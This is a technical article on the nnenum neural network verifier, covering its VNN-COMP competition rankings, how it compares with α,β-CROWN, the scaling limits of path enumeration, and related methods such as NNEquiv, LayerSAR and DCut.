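| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 59 | 84 | 67.4 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 22 | 32 | 62.5 |
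| Database networks (NN4Sys) | 1–4 | 23 | 152 | 13.7 |
| OVAL21 | 3,072 | 4 | 26 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting | 16 | 4 | 70 | 5.8 |
| ACAS Xu (unscored) | 5 | 186 | 185 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 networks from 2021 (unscored) | 3,072 | 85 | 129 | 57.2 |

The component-lifetime networks estimate how long an aircraft part will keep working. They are convolutional and have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, so nnenum's first place on this benchmark shows that it wasn't limited to networks as small as those for ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN lost 100 points here because it didn't save one of its counterexamples. With full credit for that instance, it would have scored at most 724 points, just behind nnenum's 727.

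nnenum also did well on VGGNet16, even though it ran without a GPU. The network has 138 million parameters, and the properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to more than 95,000 input values. nnenum came second, with 11 properties proved and one violation found. MN-BaB and VeriNet, which finished above it overall, each solved only six instances.

But nnenum didn't always succeed on problems with few inputs. The lighting benchmark uses 16 numbers to describe how brightness varies across a photograph, but its network has 45,000 neurons, and nnenum solved only four instances. On the lattice networks, which have just two inputs, it found all 21 violations but completed only one of the 11 proofs.

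On image networks, nnenum also found fewer violations than several other verifiers, even though it can add adversarial attacks to its search. It found 11 on MNIST, while α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, VeriNet and Debona each found 18. On the unscored CIFAR-10 benchmark, it found 19 and VeriNet found 35.

There is little evidence that nnenum solved many instances that every other tool missed. α,β-CROWN solved all 32 lattice network instances, all but one of the ACAS Xu instances, and two more instances than nnenum on the reinforcement-learning benchmark. But nnenum did complement some of the weaker tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that nnenum solved many instances with fully connected networks that PeregriNN didn't, and vice versa.

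Four scores are missing from nnenum's total, three for residual networks and one for networks that find the outline of a car in a photograph. Star sets can in principle represent a residual connection exactly, because both terms of the sum depend on the same variables α, so the program only has to add their centres and generators. nnenum's developers didn't report support for such connections until 2026.

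### 2023 to 2026: more instances solved, but a lower place

By 2023, nnenum had gained single upper and lower linear bounds and the option to use Gurobi. It solved 319 instances that year and 1,398 in 2024, an increase due mostly to the new safeNLP benchmark.

In 2025, Ali Arjomandbigdeli, a student at Stony Brook, entered the tool with Bak as supervisor. The regular track, which consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, had 16 benchmarks. nnenum entered 11 and solved 1,596 instances. Kaulen and colleagues report these scores for the seven tools that completed the competition:

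| Place | Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 2,575 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 2,437 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 2,092 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 1,872 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 1,101 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 1,596 |
| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 1,439 |

nnenum solved almost 500 more instances than NNV but finished behind it, because NNV collected points from four more benchmarks. On the benchmarks each tool entered, nnenum averaged 67 points and NNV 53. The order of these two also depended on the treatment of rounding. In the results with a small tolerance, NNV's score fell to 697.3 and nnenum moved up to fifth.

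For 2026, Doug Wehbe, Eli Pregerson and Bak reduced the memory that nnenum needs for convolutions and added some support for residual connections. They listed the same 12 benchmarks as the previous year, although the regular track had grown to 24. nnenum came eleventh out of 13.

SuperSimple, a tool that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, finished two places above nnenum. It first looks for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with approximate bounds. If both fail, it stops without an answer, because it never splits the problem into smaller ones. It ran on the same type of CPU machine as nnenum but entered every benchmark. Its higher place shows how much the scoring rewards entering many benchmarks, and how many instances a verifier can now solve without splitting.

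Bak's other entry that year, Vibecheck, did far better, finishing second to α,β-CROWN. Wehbe and Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and entered it in all the benchmarks. It combines star sets and zonotopes with optimized linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU. Some of nnenum's techniques are therefore still used near the top of the ranking, but in a different kind of verifier.

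### Why did α,β-CROWN pull ahead?

α,β-CROWN won every competition from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou and colleagues note, and won again in 2026. Breadth explains much of its lead over nnenum. In 2021, the gap between their overall scores was 595 points, and 500 of these came from benchmarks that nnenum hadn't entered. In 2022, the gap was 741 points, of which 400 came from such benchmarks. The rest came from benchmarks that both tools entered, so by then α,β-CROWN was also well ahead on networks that nnenum could analyse.

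The difference was largest on image benchmarks. On OVAL21, α,β-CROWN solved 14 instances in 2021 and 26 in 2022, while nnenum solved 3 and then 4. The images and machines may have differed between the two years, but any such changes would have affected both tools.

α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The lower line for an undecided ReLU can have any slope λ between 0 and 1. Most earlier methods choose this slope by a fixed rule, but α,β-CROWN adjusts it by gradient ascent to get the best bound for the property in question. These adjustable slopes are the "α" in its name.

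Suppose a neuron's input h lies between −1 and 3, and a later layer subtracts h/2 from the neuron's output r. The true value of r − h/2 is |h|/2, so it is never negative. With the lower line r ≥ λh, the verifier gets

r − h/2 ≥ (λ − ½)h

The three zonotopes in nnenum would use the slopes 0, ¾ and 1 here, which give lower bounds of −1.5, −0.25 and −0.5, so none of them proves the result is non-negative. The slope ½ gives a bound of exactly 0, and gradient ascent can find this slope. nnenum's triangle relaxation would also give 0, but it requires solving a linear program.

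In a deep network, α,β-CROWN can jointly optimize the slopes for the hidden layers' bounds and the final bound. Its developers say in the 2021 competition report that this can give tighter results than a typical LP-based verifier. An LP with triangle relaxations uses fixed bounds for each neuron, while the joint optimization also improves those bounds.

The "β" refers to the multipliers that α,β-CROWN uses to account for splits. It adds each split's constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0, much as complete clipping does, and adjusts β by gradient ascent too. A method that only propagates bounds through the network would ignore these constraints. Every choice of the slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound, so the program can stop optimizing at any time. These calculations also run well on a GPU.

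In 2021, α,β-CROWN already used a mixed-integer solver to tighten the bounds of as many neurons as time allowed. In 2022, it added cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove unreachable points from the relaxation, and in 2025 it added clipping. It also supports transformers and many activation functions besides ReLU, so it could enter every benchmark.

Müller and colleagues point out that the top three tools in 2022 all combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, and all three entered every benchmark. nnenum's exact search was still faster on some small networks. On property 2 and network 4-2, it was ten times as fast as α,β-CROWN in 2021, but a few such wins add little to a tool's score when every benchmark has the same weight and speed earns no bonus.

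### Did it matter that Bak helped run the competition?

Bak has co-written the official VNN-COMP reports since 2021, and the competition's website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists him as one of two general chairs for 2026. Many organizers have entered their own tools. Bak, Taylor Johnson and Changliu Liu wrote the 2021 report, and each entered a tool that year. Bak's nnenum came eighth, Johnson's NNV ninth and Liu's NV.jl tenth.

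The published rules contain no exception for organizers. The organizers' tools run on the same machines, get their scores from the same scripts and appear in the same ranking as everyone else's. The rules also make favouritism harder, because participants have to fix their tools' settings before the final test instances become public, and the organizers publish the scoring scripts and every tool's results so others can recalculate the ranking.

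A more plausible concern is that the choice of benchmarks favored nnenum. In 2022, Bak proposed VGGNet16 and the probability-density benchmark, and Veena Krish, also at Stony Brook, proposed the reinforcement-learning one. nnenum earned 271 of its 534 points on these three. But other participants also proposed benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the large residual networks and helped create NN4Sys, and came first on both.

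Without the three Stony Brook benchmarks, nnenum would have placed fifth instead of fourth. It would have fallen behind CGDTest, a testing tool that gave 41 incorrect answers that year, but stayed ahead of PeregriNN and Marabou.

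## For which networks does path enumeration work, and what followed it?

Path enumeration works best on networks with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons, and on small input sets, because these limit the number of undecided neurons and therefore the number of paths. The activation function must also be piecewise linear, so that the neuron is linear on each side of a split.

Bak and colleagues also ran their exact method on image networks with hundreds of inputs and thousands of neurons. It worked when the allowed changes to the image were small enough, but they thought it was the wrong approach for such networks.

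### Why do images cause so many splits?

Take a neuron in the first layer with input w·x + b, and let each entry of x differ from a given point x⁰ by at most ε. If z = w·x⁰ + b is the value at that point, the neuron's input ranges over

z − ε Σ |wₖ|  to  z + ε Σ |wₖ|

The neuron is undecided when |z| is smaller than ε Σ |wₖ|. More inputs add more terms to this sum. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the neuron's input can move by 0.0025 in either direction with five inputs, but by 0.39 with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, but this offsets only part of the difference. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d for d inputs, the sum still grows in proportion to √d.

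Each undecided neuron can also add more paths when the network has many inputs. By Zaslavsky's formula, 20 hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 21,700 regions. With 20 or more inputs, all 2²⁰ (about a million) on/off combinations of 20 neurons can occur.

This is why the size of the change matters so much. If the values of z are spread fairly evenly around zero, doubling ε roughly doubles the number of undecided neurons in the first layer. Going from 20 undecided neurons to 40 raises the maximum number of paths from about a million to about a trillion. By contrast, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the best verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons. They can do this only by proving large parts of the input set safe without splitting them.

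nnenum's approximations help with images too, but only up to a point. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared complete verifiers on image classifiers, and König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives detailed results for eight of them. Each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The CPU-based tools had an hour, one core and 3 GB of memory for each instance.

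With ReLU networks, nnenum solved 1,754 of 2,500 instances on handwritten digits but only 76 of 2,500 on the CIFAR-10 colour photographs, which have 3,072 inputs. It ran out of memory on the other 746 digit instances, and with ten times the memory, most of these timed out instead. On the photographs, 1,400 instances ended in errors, many of them related to the network's structure, and the other CPU-based tools had at least as many errors. nnenum ran out of memory on the remaining 1,024. It was also limited to one core and could not search in parallel, so these results understate what it can do on a larger machine.

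### Which other activation functions can it handle?

Exact analysis works for any activation function with finitely many straight pieces. Besides the leaky ReLU, Antal and colleagues cover three more:

- The hard tanh leaves its input unchanged between two limits and replaces anything outside them with the nearer limit.
- The hard sigmoid is 0 below one limit and 1 above another, with a straight line in between.
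- The unit step jumps from one constant to another.

A hard tanh neuron with limits −1 and 1 can need three children instead of two. If its input x ranges from −2 to 3, one child covers x ≤ −1, where the output is −1, another covers −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where the output is x, and the third covers x ≥ 1, where the output is 1. To store a constant output, the program sets the neuron's row of G to zero and its entry of c to the constant. With N such neurons, the worst case is 3ᴺ paths instead of 2ᴺ.

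The approximate version again covers all the pieces with one convex region. For a hard tanh whose input can pass both limits, this region has four sides instead of three. Smooth functions such as the ordinary sigmoid have no straight pieces, so no finite number of splits makes the analysis exact.

Antal and colleagues also tested both versions on eight small ReLU networks that make a drone hover, with two properties each. Exact analysis proved nine of the 16 cases safe, found three unsafe and ran out of time after 48 hours on the other four. The approximation took at most 86 seconds per case but proved none of them safe, so splitting was needed even on these small networks.

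Antal and colleagues' exact analysis was slow on the ACAS Xu networks, averaging 35,245 seconds on property 1 and 279 seconds on property 3. nnenum's exact mode had averaged 104 seconds on property 1 and about 2 seconds on property 3, running on a laptop. The computers differed, and Antal and colleagues computed the whole output set before checking it, so the comparison mainly shows how much an efficient implementation matters.

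### Proving that two networks agree

Engineers often compress a large network into a smaller one and want to know whether the two still behave alike. Teuber and colleagues extended path enumeration to this problem in NNEquiv. They consider two kinds of equivalence. The first requires the two networks' outputs to differ by less than a tolerance δ on every input in the set, and the second requires both networks to give the highest score to the same label. They prove that deciding the first kind is coNP-complete, so finding a disagreement is as hard as finding a counterexample for a single network.

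One could join the two networks into one large network and run the usual algorithm, but its weight matrices would be much larger. NNEquiv instead runs the networks one after the other:

1. Push the input star set (c, G, P) through the first network. Each path ends with an output set (c₁, G₁, P₁).
2. For each of these, go back to the original c and G but keep the smaller polytope P₁. Push (c, G, P₁) through the second network.
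3. Each path through the second network ends with (c₂, G₂, P₂). For every α in P₂, the two outputs are c₁ + G₁α and c₂ + G₂α.
4. Find the largest absolute value of any entry of (c₁ − c₂) + (G₁ − G₂)α over P₂, and compare it with δ.

Step 4 tries a zonotope first and solves LPs only if that fails. For the second kind of equivalence, NNEquiv takes each label in turn, adds the constraints under which the first network gives that label the highest score, and checks that the second network does too.

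The comparison is precise because it uses the same α for both networks. Suppose the networks compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.2) for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 0.8, so the ranges alone allow a difference of 1. The first network splits the inputs at 0, and the second splits the positive half again at 0.2. The difference is 0 on the first piece, x on the second and 0.2 on the third, so the networks agree within any tolerance above 0.2.

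The table compares the times of NNEquiv and MILPEquiv in seconds, with a limit of three hours. NNEquiv uses its best practical rule for when to stop splitting, and MILPEquiv uses a mixed-integer encoding.

| Pair of networks | Requirement | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-1 and a retrained copy | δ = 0.05 | 167 | over 10,800 |
| ACAS Xu 1-1 and a smaller network | δ = 0.05 | 85 | over 10,800 |
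| ACAS Xu 1-2 and a retrained copy | δ = 0.05 | 327 | over 10,800 |
| ACAS Xu 1-2 and a smaller network | δ = 0.05 | 109 | 320 |
| Digits, large | δ = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| Digits, small | Same label | 14 | 4 |
| Digits, medium | Same label | 95 | 4 |
| Digits, large | Same label | 13 | 26 |
| Digits, larger | Same label | 707 | 386 |

NNEquiv won on all four ACAS Xu pairs but lost on four of the five digit pairs, which have 64 inputs. For single networks, too, path enumeration does best with few inputs.

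A third tool, ReluDiff, compares two networks of the same structure neuron by neuron. It was very fast when the weights differed only by rounding, with an average difference of about 0.0001. On the retrained copies, where the average difference was 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv and timed out at strict tolerances. Path enumeration is therefore most useful for networks that behave alike but have quite different weights.

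### How does LayerSAR choose its splits?

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, built LayerSAR on top of Neurify. Like nnenum, it splits at ReLUs, but it approximates the whole network before each split and shrinks the input box afterwards:

1. Bound every neuron from above and below by linear functions of the inputs, over the current input box.
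2. If these bounds allow an unsafe output, use an LP to find an input where they do, and run the network on it.
3. If this isn't a counterexample, discard all inputs for which the bounds already prove safety. Then find the first layer with an undecided neuron and split at the neuron in that layer whose input has the widest range.
4. For each half, solve two LPs per input to find the smallest box around it. Run the network on a few points of the box, such as its middle, and go back to step 1.

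Discarding safe inputs can be very effective. In the two-neuron network from earlier sections, outputs of 2.5 or more are unsafe, and the first relaxation gives y ≤ x₁ + 2. Only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.5 can violate the property, so the box shrinks to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Both neurons' inputs now range from −0.5 to 2, and the top edge of each triangle becomes r ≤ 0.8h + 0.4. Adding the two gives

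y ≤ 0.8(h₁ + h₂) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

which proves the property. nnenum's abstraction refinement needed two splits here. LayerSAR would make one split before it shrank the box, but in this case the smaller box is enough on its own.

Restricting splits to the first layer with an undecided neuron avoids ghost splits, because each neuron's input there is still an exact linear function of the network's inputs. In later layers, only approximate bounds are available, and a neuron can remain undecided after a split. Yin and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the splitting rule and running all 180 instances of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4:

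| Neuron to split | Total time in seconds | Instances not verified |
|---|---|---|
| First undecided layer, widest range | 188 | 0 |
| First undecided layer, most dependent neurons | 215 | 0 |
| First undecided layer, first in order | 235 | 0 |
| First undecided layer, narrowest range | 261 | 0 |
| Any layer, most dependent neurons | 4,978 | 20 |
| Any layer, by gradient | 7,066 | 21 |
| Any layer, at random | 73,241 | 17 |

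"Dependent neurons" are those whose state the split would also fix. The last three rules failed on some instances because Yin and colleagues let them split each neuron only once. The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice of neuron within it. Splitting neurons in order, as nnenum does, increased the time by only 25%.

Shrinking the box mattered even more. When LayerSAR updated the range of only one input, it needed 1.5 billion subproblems instead of 1.2 million, and the time rose from 188 seconds to five days. In LayerSAR, a smaller box tightens the relaxation of every later neuron, so the search can stop earlier. In nnenum's exact mode, it only saved some sign tests, and Contract-LP, which shrinks the box in a similar way, was slower than Contract-Simple.

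On the same 180 instances, LayerSAR took 188 seconds and nnenum took 400, which gives the published speedup of 2.1. Part of the difference is probably Python's startup time. On property 4, nnenum averaged 0.8 seconds per network, and starting Python had taken about 0.6 seconds on Bak's laptop. If startup took as long in this comparison, subtracting it from all 180 runs would lower the speedup to about 1.6. The speedup was also smaller on the harder properties, at 2.0 for property 1 and 1.7 for property 2.

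The result held only partly for images. On digit networks with medium-sized changes, LayerSAR proved fewer cases safe than nnenum did, because its linear bounds are less precise than star sets. With larger changes, where more cases are unsafe, LayerSAR was better than nnenum at finding counterexamples.

### Cutting the input box at an angle

Many verifiers split the input box instead of a neuron, usually by halving the range of one input. This keeps every piece a box, but it can be a poor way to settle a ReLU. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

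y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output never exceeds 1, but halving the inputs can't prove it. However small the pieces are, one of them has its corner at (1, 1). If that piece is a square with side s, then x₂ − x₁ ranges from −s to s, and the relaxation gives

y ≤ x₁ + (x₂ − x₁ + s)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + s)/2

At the corner, this bound is 1 + s/2, which is always above 1. A single cut along x₁ = x₂ solves the problem, because the output is exactly x₂ on one side and x₁ on the other.

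nnenum makes such cuts anyway, since a star set can store any linear inequality. The verifier of Hjort and Rezine, DCut, brings them to a method based on boxes. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, then uses LPs to find a box in the new coordinates. The cut becomes a side of this box, so the neuron's sign is no longer in doubt. DCut also remembers the bounds it found in earlier coordinates.

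Unlike LayerSAR, DCut can choose a neuron in any layer. If it has only approximate bounds on the neuron's input, a third subproblem may remain in which the neuron is still undecided, and Hjort and Rezine can't guarantee that the search ends.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, which halves one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the instances. On one instance of property 1, it proved 17,532 subproblems safe, while ReluVal needed 621,592. But DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the instances, because its LPs take longer than ReluVal's simple interval calculations. They didn't compare DCut with nnenum.

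### Is it worth combining nnenum with other verifiers?

Different verifiers fail on different instances, so a user could run several at once and take the first answer. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) presents a framework for such portfolios. Whether nnenum is worth including depends on the other tools in the portfolio.

Running both nnenum and PeregriNN would clearly have beaten running either one alone on the 2022 competition's fully connected networks. By König's count, nnenum solved 411 instances there and PeregriNN solved 397, but the two sets differed. A larger portfolio still may not need either tool. Suppose tool A solves instances 1, 2 and 3, and tool B solves 3, 4 and 5. They complement each other well, but if the portfolio also has a tool C that solves all five, removing A or B loses nothing.

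König measures this with the marginal contribution, the number of instances that no other tool in the portfolio solves. Among the seven CPU-based tools, nnenum contributed only 1 instance and PeregriNN 2. With the GPU-based tools included, both contributed 0, and α,β-CROWN alone solved 448 instances. On convolutional and residual networks, nnenum contributed 17 instances to the CPU-based portfolio but none once the GPU-based tools were added. Marabou still contributed 36, so it complemented α,β-CROWN much better than nnenum did.

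Results on König's own image benchmark were similar. Running nnenum and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 1,817 digit instances, while running VeriNet alone for a full hour solved 1,799. When König gave the GPU-based tools about 1/47 of the time to account for their higher price, nnenum's marginal contribution was still zero.

nnenum looks better to a user who has only CPUs and mainly wants proofs. By König's count, it proved 1,686 digit instances robust, slightly more than any other CPU-based tool. On the photographs, it proved all 26 instances that any of these tools could prove, but found only 50 of the 946 known violations. A natural partner for it would therefore be a tool that is good at finding counterexamples, such as Neurify, which found 895.
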